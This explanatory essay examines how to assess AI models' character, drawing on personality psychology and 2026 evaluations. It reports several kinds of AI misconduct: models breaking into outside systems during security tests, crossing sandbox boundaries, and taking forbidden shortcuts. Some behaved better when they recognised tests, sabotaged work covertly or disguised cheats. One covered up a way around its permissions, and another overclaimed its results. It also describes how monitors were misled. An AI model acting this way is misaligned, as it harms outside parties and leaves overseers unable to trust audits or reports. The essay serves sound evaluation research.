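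Much of the verbosity result also depends on one model. GPT-5.4 Nano rated its own verbosity 3.7 standard deviations below average, by far the lowest of the 25, and people also rated it the least verbose. Without it, the individual model scores in the appendix of Contreras's paper give a correlation of only about .1. (The judges' scores in that appendix don't match the main results. On verbosity they correlate about −.2 with people's ratings, compared with the reported .53, so that column probably contains an error.)

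Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, apply the same idea to the whole matrix. They estimate each trait from several items, correct all the correlations for measurement error, and then test Campbell and Fiske's criteria statistically instead of by eye. They demonstrate the method with data on 18,047 people. A sample of 25 models, many from the same few companies, would give it very little data.

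### Where judges and people differ

On responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated .53 with the AI judges' ratings and .18 with people's. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges would conclude that it worked quite well. Models may share an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, and use it both to describe themselves and to judge one another. Contreras suspects something like this, because the correlation with the AI judges' ratings rose to .67 after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks.

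The difference between .53 and .18 is uncertain. It is statistically significant (*p* = .042), but only on a single test that doesn't correct for having five traits to choose from. Part of the difference also comes from noise in people's ratings. Even if people and judges had perceived exactly the same thing, the unreliability of people's ratings alone would have reduced .53 to about .36 (.53 × √.47). The interval around the observed .18 runs from −.21 to .46, which includes .36.

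Contreras also tested, allowing for noise, whether self-reports, people's ratings and judges' ratings all reflect one common trait. If they do, and their errors are independent, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, .53 × .59, or a little over .31. The observed correlation is .18, but with so few models the shortfall could be chance. An earlier version of the analysis seemed to rule out a single common trait, but that result disappeared after Contreras corrected a scoring mistake. He now calls the pattern suggestive.

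The judges' verbosity ratings correlated .87 with word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings. Contreras takes this as a sign of the judges' known bias about length. The statement being rated was about whether the model gave more information than the user asked for. A long answer to a difficult question may not do that, so a judge that went by length alone would mistake thorough answers for verbose ones.

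But people's verbosity ratings have a reliability of only .31, so even a perfect measure would correlate about .56 with them. Correcting for this noise raises their correlation with word count to about .79, not far below the judges' .87. People rated only 300 of the 2,500 replies whose words the program counted, which would also lower their correlation. People may well follow length about as closely as the judges do, but less consistently.

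The study does not settle whether judges can replace people in rating deference, the trait for which an evaluator would most want to know. People's and judges' ratings of deference correlated at only .25, with an interval from −.21 to .59. The kind of replies they rated may partly explain this. In the café owner's session, the model's deference became visible only after she pushed back. Only two of the study's 20 prompts include an earlier exchange followed by pushback, and Contreras assigned both to responsiveness. The other 18 are single messages, so the study covers short replies rather than long transcripts, where a model has time to give way.

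### When the rating and the behaviour come from the same text

Suppose an AI judge reads forty of a model's bookkeeping sessions and gives the model a low candour score for hiding several failed checks. An evaluator then counts the hidden checks in the same sessions, repeats this for other models, and finds that the scores and counts correlate .90. This shows that the judge can notice hidden checks, but not that its scores predict how a model will behave in its next forty sessions.

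Psychologists call it *criterion contamination* when a rating, or the evidence behind it, has helped to produce the criterion, the standard used to check that rating. The rating and the criterion then agree partly because of this overlap, whether or not the rating is accurate.

The built-in part can be large. Suppose half the variance between models' error counts in one batch of sessions comes from lasting differences in candour, and half from what happened to come up in that batch. Error counts from two batches will then correlate .50. If a judge's scores correlate .90 with the errors counted in the batch it read, they will correlate only .90 × .50, or .45, with the errors counted in a fresh batch.

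Contreras's results are open to this problem. People rated a subset of the replies that the judges rated, and the program counted words in those same replies, so the judges' .87 correlation with word count compares two measures of the same texts. The self-reports came from separate conversations and were tested on how well they predicted the models' behaviour in these replies, which is harder. The gap between the judges' .51 correlation with people's ratings and the self-reports' .09 therefore exaggerates how much better observers do. The harder test probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the self-reports on guardedness would have failed even an easier one.

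Contamination can also occur when one rater sees another's ratings. Campbell and Fiske analysed a study in which 124 trainee clinical psychologists rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days. Staff saw both sets of ratings before rating the trainees on the same 22 traits. Staff and teammate ratings correlated .43 on average across the traits, while teammate and self-ratings, which were made separately, correlated .21. Campbell and Fiske presumed that the staff were little influenced, because they had so much other evidence, but still gave most weight to the separate ratings. Staff and teammates may also have agreed better because both were rating someone else, so these figures can't show how much of the .43 came from copying.

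A rating of one set of texts is enough for some purposes. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) treats its AI judges' scores as estimates of the personality that comes across in a model's utterances, not as measurements of the model's "true" personality. Agreement between the judges and people who read the same texts supports that limited claim, but someone choosing a bookkeeping model needs the stronger claim about the model itself.

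### A stronger test

An evaluator could test the stronger claim by separating the evidence for the ratings from the evidence for the behaviour:

1. Run each model through two batches of bookkeeping sessions, with different clients and different planted errors.
2. Have human and AI raters score candour and politeness from the first batch only, without the models' names.
3. Have a program count outcomes in the second batch. For candour, the outcome is the share of planted errors the model tells the client about, among those that the tool log shows it came across.
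4. Publish the expected results before counting.
5. Put the ratings and counts into a matrix, and check whether candour ratings predict reported errors better than politeness ratings do.

The count needs enough sessions to be reliable. Suppose models report half of the errors on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With one error per session, the count's reliability is about .50 with ten sessions and about .80 with forty.

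Finding enough models is harder. If ratings and counts correlate .45 across 25 models, the 95 percent interval runs from .07 to .72, so the ratings could be nearly useless or very good. With 100 models, the interval would run from .28 to .59. Contreras estimates that reliably detecting a correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. An evaluator could reach 50 or 100 cases by giving each model several sets of instructions, but the results would then partly reflect the instructions.

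Automatically counted outcomes still need checking. Contreras counted phrases such as "I can't" and advice to consult a professional, expecting guarded models to use them more, but people's guardedness ratings correlated −.42 with that count. The count had apparently picked up polite deflections, since the prompts invited caution more than outright refusal, and Contreras rightly declined to interpret the result. The response to a planted error is a better outcome to measure because an evaluator can say in advance what a candid bookkeeper would do about the error.

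Several 2026 studies have parts of this design. Kocielnik and colleagues scored behaviour with tasks and moved the questions to separate conversations, but they tested models' self-reports, not observers' ratings. *ActTraitBench* (2026) gives models tasks that were refined to match people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire. This ties each task to a human trait, but the match may look better than it is because the researchers repeatedly revised the tasks using the same correlations that measure the match. They recommend checking the final tasks on new participants. An AI judge also converts the models' responses into trait scores, so the measure of behaviour is itself a rating that depends on the judge, the prompt and the rubric.

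Contreras has released all the replies and ratings, so anyone could run a partial version of the stronger test by correlating the judges' verbosity ratings from ten of the prompts with word counts from the other ten. If the correlation, originally .87, stayed high, the judges would have picked up a lasting difference between models in how much they write. If it fell sharply, much of the original correlation would have come from rating and counting the same replies.

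## Do ratings from tests predict conduct elsewhere?

A judge's ratings of a model's candour might predict how it behaves in new bookkeeping sessions staged by the same evaluator, but not how it behaves when a client uses it with different instructions, different tools and higher stakes. Psychologists argued for about twenty years over whether people's traits carry over from one situation to another, and much the same argument applies to AI models.

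### Single acts and averages

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed studies that tested people for the same trait in more than one situation, such as by giving them several chances to cheat. Their conduct in one situation seldom correlated more than about .30 with their conduct in another. Mischel concluded that psychologists had greatly overrated broad traits, and some readers even decided that traits were an illusion.

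Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure, like an exam with one question. He had people record their feelings and actions every day for about a month. One day's record predicted another's poorly, but averages over about two weeks often correlated with each other at .80 or more.

Suppose half of all bookkeeping models report an awkward fact to the client 70 percent of the time, and the other half 30 percent. Despite this big difference in candour, conduct in one session correlates only .16 with conduct in another, because even the candid models stay silent in three sessions out of ten. The Spearman–Brown formula, with sessions in place of raters, gives the reliability of an average over several sessions.

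| Sessions in a batch | Correlation with the average of another such batch | Correlation with one further session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .16 | .16 |
| 10 | .66 | .32 |
| 40 | .88 | .38 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | .40 |

Epstein was right that averages predict other averages very well. But even someone who knew each model's candour perfectly could predict its next single act with a correlation of only .40, which is a problem when that act matters.

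Averaging also helps only with the kind of situation that was averaged. Mischel and Philip Peake answered Epstein in 1982 with data on students' conscientiousness. Averaging over occasions made conduct within one situation look very stable, but it increased agreement between situations much less. In the bookkeeping example, suppose half of the lasting difference between models is specific to the kind of work, so that a model may be frank about tax and evasive about late invoices. The average over forty tax sessions would still correlate .88 with that of forty other tax sessions, but only .44 with that of forty invoice sessions. No number of sessions could raise the second correlation above .50. An evaluator who checked reliability only on tax sessions would find the .88 and miss the weaker correlation with invoice sessions.

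William Fleeson proposed in 2001 that a trait is a distribution of momentary states. He asked people several times a day how talkative or hard-working they had just been. Each person's answers varied widely, and most introverts were quite extraverted at times, but a person's average hardly changed from week to week. On this view, if a model misleads a client once in 200 sessions, that session is part of its character, and an average score describes only the middle of the distribution.

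### A model with a new job

Strictly speaking, a model with new instructions is a new target for rating. A client who will use one fixed setup can have that setup rated, but a developer who releases the same model into thousands of setups can't rate each one. Tools matter as much as instructions, because a model with access to a company's ledger can make a wrong entry itself, whereas a model without access can at worst give bad advice.

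*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (May 2026) tested GPT-5.2 under every combination of six personality instructions (high on one Big Five trait, or none), three roles (chat partner, salesperson in an electronics shop, or customer there) and three styles (emotional, rational, or none). Each of the 54 combinations produced twenty short dialogues in English and twenty in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored the personality GPT-5.2 expressed.

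The table covers the English dialogues with no assigned style. It shows how much of the variation in each trait came from instructing the model to be high on that trait, how much from the role, and how much from particular pairings of the two.

| Trait | Instruction | Role | Pairing | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .25 | .42 | .12 | .20 |
| Conscientiousness | .13 | .17 | .20 | .50 |
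| Extraversion | .29 | .25 | .00 | .46 |
| Agreeableness | .05 | .08 | .02 | .85 |

For openness, the job mattered more than the instruction to be open. Neuroticism was the exception, with the instruction accounting for .93 of the variation. Working as a salesperson also made the personalities more alike, except for the neurotic one, much as extraverts and introverts behave alike on a bus in Funder's example. Style had its largest effects on conscientiousness and agreeableness. The Japanese results were broadly similar.

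The remaining .85 for agreeableness is variation between dialogues with identical prompts. Some of it is probably noise in Gemini's scoring, since a second judge's agreeableness scores correlated only .50 with Gemini's, compared with .90 for neuroticism. GPT-5.2 may also be so agreeable by default that telling it to be agreeable has little effect.

This is good evidence that a model's score from casual chat won't hold when it is selling in a shop. It is weaker evidence against rating character, because the study used only one model. Mischel's correlations measured whether people keep the same *rank order* across situations. If every model becomes less adventurous by the same amount when it sells televisions, a ranking made from casual chat is still correct in the shop. Testing that would require many models in each role.

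In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues reached the much harsher conclusion that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour at all. They gave more than two dozen models personality questionnaires, mostly with random sampling of answers switched off, and shuffled the questions into 250 different orders. Larger models answered more consistently, but even those with over 400 billion parameters gave answers to the same question with a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Rewording the questions made the largest models' answers vary more, as did letting models reason first. The reasoning seems to have led to different answers on different runs, although it generally made models more certain of each one.

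The conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Tosato and colleagues measured answers to questionnaires, which predict models' conduct so poorly that unstable answers needn't mean unstable conduct. The model could also usually see its earlier answers, so changing the order of the questions changed what it had just read. And a deviation of .3 on one question is only for a single answer. The Big Five questionnaire they used has about nine questions per trait, so if the errors were independent, a trait's average would be off by only about .1.

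### Is the variation the character?

Mischel came to believe that people do have character. In 1994, he, Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright reported on children whom observers had watched for weeks at a summer camp. Two children could be equally aggressive overall, but one lashed out mainly when adults warned him and the other mainly when children his own age approached him. These patterns tended to recur, and Mischel and Shoda came to treat such links between situation and behaviour as the personality itself.

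In bookkeeping, for example, one model might report 90 percent of its clients' mistakes but only 30 percent of its own, while another reports 60 percent of each. Both average 60 percent, so a trait score for candour would hide the first model's tendency to report its own mistakes far less often than its clients', which is more useful to know than the average.

Any inconsistency can look like a pattern after the fact, so a pattern should count only if it recurs in fresh sessions and someone can recognise the situation in advance. The order of questions in a questionnaire doesn't meet the second requirement, because no client could use it to predict anything. A change of job does, because the client knows which job she has given the model.

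Whether a pattern recurs seems to depend on the trait. In Kocielnik and colleagues' tests, models' implicit bias held steady from one conversation to another, while their sycophancy didn't carry over at all. The sceptics may therefore be right about sycophancy, at least as that task measured it, and wrong about bias. On the whole, the if–then view fits the evidence better than the view that there is nothing to rate. It also requires much more testing, because evaluators need enough sessions in every kind of situation, including some they may not have thought of.

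### When the situation is a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could undermine the whole method. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, compares evaluation awareness with the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people in experiments to act differently when they know they are being observed.

If models can recognise tests, an audit can rank them in the wrong order, which leniency does not do. Suppose model A recognises 40 percent of tests. It misbehaves in 5 percent of the tests it recognises and in 20 percent of the situations it thinks are real. An audit would find misconduct in 14 percent of sessions, compared with 20 percent in ordinary use. Model B recognises 80 percent of tests, and misbehaves in 5 percent of the tests it recognises and 30 percent of the situations it thinks are real. The audit would find misconduct in only 10 percent of B's sessions,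 so B would look better than A even though it behaves worse in ordinary use.

Anthropic tried to reduce evaluation awareness in Petri 2.0. It distinguished cues that a scenario needs, such as giving the model unusual authority, from cues that come from sloppy writing, such as an implausible user or contradictory tool results. A classifier checked each of the auditor's messages and sent unrealistic ones back for rewriting, and staff revised the seeds by hand. On Claude models, the classifier alone cut evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2 percent, the revised seeds alone by 21.7 percent, and the two together by 47.3 percent.

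Rates of misconduct stayed broadly the same for most models, but awareness of being tested may still have been holding misconduct down. Anthropic tracked only awareness that models put into words and had no firm evidence about unstated awareness. The changes also made some opportunities for misconduct harder to notice, which could have hidden a rise.

Models have since become better at recognising tests. Anthropic reported that test awareness affected a choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32 percent for Opus 5 in July. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. This is a good objection, because readers of the audit need to know what the model would have done in those transcripts if it had taken them for real, and the 43 percent figure is compatible with either a slight or a very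 large correction to the scores.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, made a quick attempt at such an estimate. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of runs. With one added line, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, that fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent.

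This result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may also have worked partly as a hint to behave. Still, the experiment takes little work, and a developer could run it across a whole audit. peralice also describes nearly being fooled by some of Fable 5.2's remaining cheats. They looked at first like grading errors because the model described an innocent solution, but its code used different numbers from the ones it had described.

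Other experiments manipulate awareness more directly. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing thoughts about being tested from a model's reasoning made it act covertly more often, and inserting such thoughts made it do so less often. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* found that altering the internal signals of awareness in open-weight models affected safety differently from model to model. It also notes that a model may comply *more* readily with a harmful request if it decides nothing real is at stake.

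Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) staged a simulated research project in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion of a test, and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. According to the overview *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark named the organisations that usually run such tests and called the scenarios classic traps, but still took covert actions.

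### What the audits missed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. These incidents are a rare chance to check audit scores against behaviour that had real consequences and in which no auditor scripted the other roles. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases. In each, a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network as an exercise. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access, and it got into outsiders' systems.

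Mythos 5 caused the most serious case. Its system card had rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, slightly worse than Mythos Preview's and better than that of every other earlier Claude model. Anthropic had also reported that Mythos 5 sometimes acted recklessly or destructively to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity suggested it knew it was doing wrong. In late July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 still described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low. After the disclosures, Anthropic rated the risk from its next models as low rather than very low, because the incidents had made it less certain.

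The audits found the right kinds of fault but badly underestimated their severity. Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both, but the company concedes that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

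One reason is that Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. The runs also took 10 to 34 hours of active work, far longer than a typical audit conversation. The audits lacked what Funder calls *relevance*, so better judges would not have helped.

Conduct like this can be rare overall and common in one situation. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet, and found six runs with such conduct. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in an exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) says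 the actions caused no real-world harm. The two counts aren't directly comparable, since many of the 141,000 transcripts probably involved no internet access, but an average over all tests would have almost completely hidden the 9-in-43 rate.

The audits did give one faint warning. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one without some of the exercises that teach a model to accept failure when something legitimately blocks its task. That version scored slightly worse in the alignment tests, but the drop was within the usual variation between runs, so nobody could tell whether it was a real decline or chance. Staff found that version more pleasant to use. Anthropic released it, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

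After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations of similar situations. One was a security exercise with no permitted solution. Others were ordinary coding and data tasks that a model couldn't finish without crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it was meant to stay in. The table shows how often each model took a severely harmful action in the security exercise and how often it tried to cross the boundary in the coding and data tasks.

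| Model | Security exercise | Sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 got comparable ratings in the general audit, but their rates in the security exercise differ by a factor of two. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models in all these simulations, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary more often. The rank correlation between the two columns is zero. These are rates over many runs, so noise in single acts can't fully explain the result, which looks much like what Mischel and Peake found in students. With only eight models, though, the true correlation could be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Anthropic doubts that the simulations rank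 its models precisely. The 82 percent also doesn't show that audits can predict incidents, because Anthropic designed the exercise after the incidents to reproduce them.

### What the models claimed to believe

Throughout its incident, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had withdrawn that judgment and regretted drawing strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's self-reports.

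The company changed its mind partly because it reran the transcripts from chosen points with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but acted much as before, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Both models look reckless in the original transcripts, but only Opus 4.7 responds to learning that it lacks permission, a difference that a client would want to know about.

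Rerunning a model can also show that a rating was too favourable. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, which looks like conscience. When Anthropic restarted it from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5 percent of the time.

An AI monitor that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 transcript repeated the mistake the company had made in July. It flagged only about 1 percent of the actions when it could see the model's reasoning, which persuaded it that the environment was simulated, and about 50 percent when the reasoning was removed. Hiding the reasoning would not always help, though, since the monitor caught the internal research model's problem only because that model had written about the harm. An evaluator could have one judge read the full transcript and another read only the actions, then look closely wherever their scores differ.

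A model may well behave better if it thinks someone is grading its conduct and worse if it thinks nothing it does has consequences. Fable 5.2 cheated less when told that someone was measuring its behaviour. In the simulated security exercise, every run in which a model did severe harm included a claim that something was fake. For Mythos 5, the claim covered the whole environment in 76 percent of such runs and only the people in the other 24 percent. A single score for "evaluation awareness" would combine these two beliefs, which push the audit's results in opposite directions.

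Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), who investigated the incident for AISI, recommend in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that harmful conduct in a simulation count as important evidence of misalignment, whatever the model says about simulations in its reasoning and even if it is right. In their replications, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people.

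The lower rates of severe harm for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are harder to interpret. Anthropic credits better training and has some evidence. A version of Mythos 5 given more alignment exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models improved through training or through awareness of being evaluated. More simulations of the same kind can't easily settle this, since the model can recognise those too.

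Evaluators can at least test for a danger once they know about it. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI used Petri to simulate security exercises like those in the incidents. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Anthropic's audits had produced no such warning about Mythos 5, and AISI knew which situation to simulate only because of the incidents with earlier models.

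## What do narrative and clinical assessments add?

Rubrics and staged tests cover only the traits and situations their designers thought of. Psychologists also have methods that don't start from a list, such as asking a person for her life story, or talking with her for many hours, and then describing what they found. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a psychiatrist's assessment of the model and a section of staff impressions. Such descriptions can include things that scores leave out, but Anthropic reports no test of whether these two fit Mythos Preview better than they fit any other model.

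### Coding a life story

In *The Life Story Interview*, the psychologist Dan McAdams (2007) asks people to divide their lives into two to seven chapters, as if for a book. They then describe scenes such as a high point, a low point and a turning point, and say what they expect in the next chapter. McAdams treats the resulting story as a level of personality distinct from traits.

Trained coders can score the stories numerically for particular themes. *Narrative Identity* (McAdams and McLean, 2013) defines several of these themes. Suppose that Ruth, the accountant, gives as her low point the day she found that she had made a mistake in a client's tax return. She kept quiet for a month because she was afraid of losing him, then told him, and he has trusted her more ever since. *Agency* is how far the teller affects her own life, and Ruth would score fairly high because she decided to speak.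 *Communion* is connection with other people, which the story shows through the client's trust. The scene is also a *redemption*, because something bad leads to something good. In a *contamination*, a good event turns bad.

McAdams, Hoffman and colleagues (1996), in *Themes of Agency and Communion In Significant Autobiographical Scenes*, coded agency and communion in accounts from more than 350 people. Coders usually practise on spare stories, discuss their disagreements and then score the study's stories separately. Researchers commonly want agreement of about .70 or higher before they use the codes. Syed and Nelson (2015), in *Guidelines for Establishing Reliability When Coding Narrative Data*, describe reliability as evolving over the course of a project. That view is sensible, but coders who train together may learn to make the same mistakes.

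The codes seem to be informative. McAdams and McLean describe a study in which psychotherapy patients wrote about their treatment before each of at least 12 sessions. Agency in their accounts increased before their symptoms improved, so the increase wasn't just a result of feeling better.

Ruth's story also contains information that a candour score would leave out. It gives the order of events (a month of silence, then disclosure) and a motive for the silence. It contradicts her own rating of 5 for candour, and it suggests that her candour fails when the mistake is hers and the client might leave. An evaluator could test whether that pattern holds.

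A narrative that an AI model writes about itself is a long self-report and has the same weaknesses as a short one. But an observer can write a narrative from the record. Anthropic describes a session in which a model's command-line tool returned no output. Over 847 attempts, the model tried increasingly strange workarounds, such as writing its output as filenames, and labelled one of them a "desperate hack". It then drafted and redrafted an apology. The model would score high on persistence, but the score would not show how its persistence changed during the session.

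### Twenty hours with a psychiatrist

The outside psychiatrist used a psychodynamic approach, which looks for unconscious patterns and emotional conflicts behind behaviour. The client says whatever comes to mind, even if it is rude or makes no sense. The psychiatrist held three or four half-hour sessions a week with an early version of Mythos Preview, for about 20 hours in total. Each four-to-six-hour block of sessions took place in a single context window, the text a model can take into account at once.

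The psychiatrist identified three core concerns: aloneness and discontinuity, uncertainty about identity, and a felt compulsion to perform and earn its worth. The model's main emotions were curiosity and anxiety. The psychiatrist described a "relatively healthy neurotic organization", with good impulse control and a firm grip on reality, but the model worried too much, monitored itself and complied compulsively. It was also "hyper-attuned to the therapist's every word". The psychiatrist found no psychosis or severe personality disturbance.

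Anthropic calls the work exploratory and notes that the model had no memory from one block to the next and no life history in the usual sense. It also says the psychiatrist used the clinical concepts to interpret the conversations, not as evidence that the model works the way a person does.

The psychiatrist's 20 hours were split into blocks of four to six hours with no memory carried between them, so the psychiatrist in effect met a new client about four times. If the same conflicts emerged each time without prompting, they probably weren't an accident of one conversation, but Anthropic doesn't report the blocks separately.

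The psychiatrist also devised a test that is easier to check, with 400 emotionally charged prompts meant to provoke eight psychological defences, such as denial, and 75 control prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the replies with a clinical rubric and found a defence in 2 percent of Mythos Preview's replies, compared with 4 percent for Opus 4.6 and 15 percent for Opus 4. The gap between 2 and 4 percent is about eight or ten replies and could be chance, but the gap with Opus 4 is far too large to be chance. The judge and all the models compared were Claude models.

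Other evidence in the same card casts doubt on some of the psychiatrist's predictions. The psychiatrist predicted that Claude would probably evaluate its own behaviour accurately, even when facing internal conflicts. But Eleos AI Research, which interviewed and tested two other versions of the model, found that its stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which ones it chose. It said it preferred creative and complex tasks, but didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones. Anthropic also reports that early versions occasionally took reckless actions during technical work and that one covered up a way around its permissions. The psychiatrist noted no unethical behaviour, but a therapy session gives a model little chance to do either of these things.

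### What staff and onlookers noticed

Anthropic added the impressions section because it wasn't releasing Mythos Preview to the public, who would normally form and share their own impressions. Anthropic asks readers to treat these observations as illustrative, not as evidence for or against the formal evaluations.

For part of the section, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to staff discussions about it on Slack, the company's internal chat, and asked it to describe its own patterns. It said that it offers its own ideas, stands its ground, and writes densely for a reader who already knows what it knows. One copy summed itself up as "a sharp collaborator with strong opinions and a compression habit". Different copies gave consistent answers, but their agreement is weak evidence because they had all read the same discussions. The account is best treated as the model's summary of what staff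 thought of it. Anthropic also warns that the model tends to tell overly crisp stories.

The staff's own observations are more useful, because some concern behaviour that few evaluators would think to score. Users found the model warm and perceptive in conversation, but some staff found it "disrespectful" when it gave work to subagents (other AI agents working under it), saying that it shouted commands and provided too little context. An evaluator who rated only its manner with users would have missed this. The contrast is the kind of if–then pattern that Mischel looked for in people.

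Staff also noticed that Mythos Preview tried to end conversations earlier than they expected. This informal impression led to a countable result when Anthropic connected the model to a copy of itself 200 times and found something similar. According to *Section 7*, an outside summary of this part of the card, 55 percent of those conversations ended in circular talk about being unable to finish.

The AI Village provides descriptions of models' character from outside the laboratories. In this public experiment, four or more models at a time share a group chat, each with its own computer, and pursue a goal such as selling merchandise. Tekofsky's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* describes 11 models after five months. OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list and spent weeks on spreadsheets. Claude Opus 4 sold the most merchandise but claimed at least twice the results it had achieved.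 Google's Gemini mistook its own failures to click buttons for software bugs in most cases, and despaired over them until the organisers gave it a pep talk.

These descriptions are vivid and specific, and they cover far more time than a typical test. But they may also reflect the models' circumstances. Each agent keeps written notes and rereads them at every step, so a model that has recorded 37 software faults will probably record its next misclick as another. The agents also encourage one another's mistakes. Gemini's despair may therefore be specific to one set of notes and one group of agents. The organisers could test this by starting several copies of Gemini with empty notes and in different groups.

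A reputation can also affect how observers interpret later behaviour. When the agents asked for help finding a missing file, the organisers assumed the agents had imagined it. The file existed, but o3 had forgotten to name it.

### Would the portrait fit any model?

In a classroom demonstration in the 1940s, a psychologist gave 39 students the same character sketch, which each student believed was personal. On average, they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. Similarly, "opinionated, but sometimes overconfident" would suit many AI models. A more specific description, such as "curt with subagents", could more easily be wrong, so it is more informative if it holds up.

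The psychiatrist's findings are open to the same doubt, because the long sessions involved only one model and one assessor. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, give a reason to take that doubt seriously. They treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients, and the models described their training as a chaotic childhood and their safety corrections as punishment. A recurring theme was that their worth depends on being useful, which is very close to the compulsion the psychiatrist found in Claude. The three models' profiles across all the themes had similarities of .947 to .971, where 1 means identical proportions. Some of that similarity is the effect Cronbach described, because the same themes are common in all three. Gemini's responses did show more shame, and Grok's more vigilance.

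The interviewer's manner also made a large difference. Khadangi and colleagues ended 100 of their 525 sessions with the GAD-7, a seven-question test for anxiety. Scores fell in the moderate or severe range for people in 80 percent of sessions with a warm interviewer, 96 percent with one who used cognitive therapy techniques, and none with a neutral one. The models named the test in all 100 sessions, which isn't surprising, since their training data include clinical questionnaires. The data also include case studies and trauma memoirs, from which a model can learn how therapy clients are expected to answer.

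Therapy explains only part of the story. Talk of training, evaluation and constraint also appeared when the researchers replaced the therapy with a performance review, although a review invites such talk too. The emotional language depended much more on the interviewer. A psychiatrist who uses only one style of interviewing can't tell which themes depend on that style. Some of the apparent symptoms may also be accurate descriptions. For example, talk of discontinuity would be troubling in a person, but it is correct for a model that keeps no memory between conversations.

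### Matching portraits to new transcripts

Since the 1930s, psychologists have tested personality descriptions by giving judges unlabelled descriptions and separate material from the same people, then counting how many the judges paired correctly. By the late 1940s, this method had supported trained clinicians' readings of projective tests, such as inkblots, but not the claims of handwriting analysts.

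For AI models, it could work like this:

1. Several assessors each interview five models, without being told which is which, and write a portrait of each.
2. Other staff collect new transcripts from the same models in situations that the assessors never saw.
3. Someone removes the models' names and disguises their style.
4. Readers who have seen none of this before match the five portraits to the five sets of transcripts.

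A reader who guesses will get one match right on average, however many portraits there are. With five portraits, the chance of guessing all of them correctly is 1 in 120, but the chance of guessing at least three correctly is 11 in 120, or about 9 percent. Three correct matches from one reader are therefore weak evidence. Several readers would give a firmer result if each gets a fresh set of transcripts.

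Staff noticed that Mythos Preview often uses the word "wedge" and British spellings. Step 3 matters because a reader could identify Mythos Preview's portrait from those habits alone, without learning whether the model holds its position when challenged.

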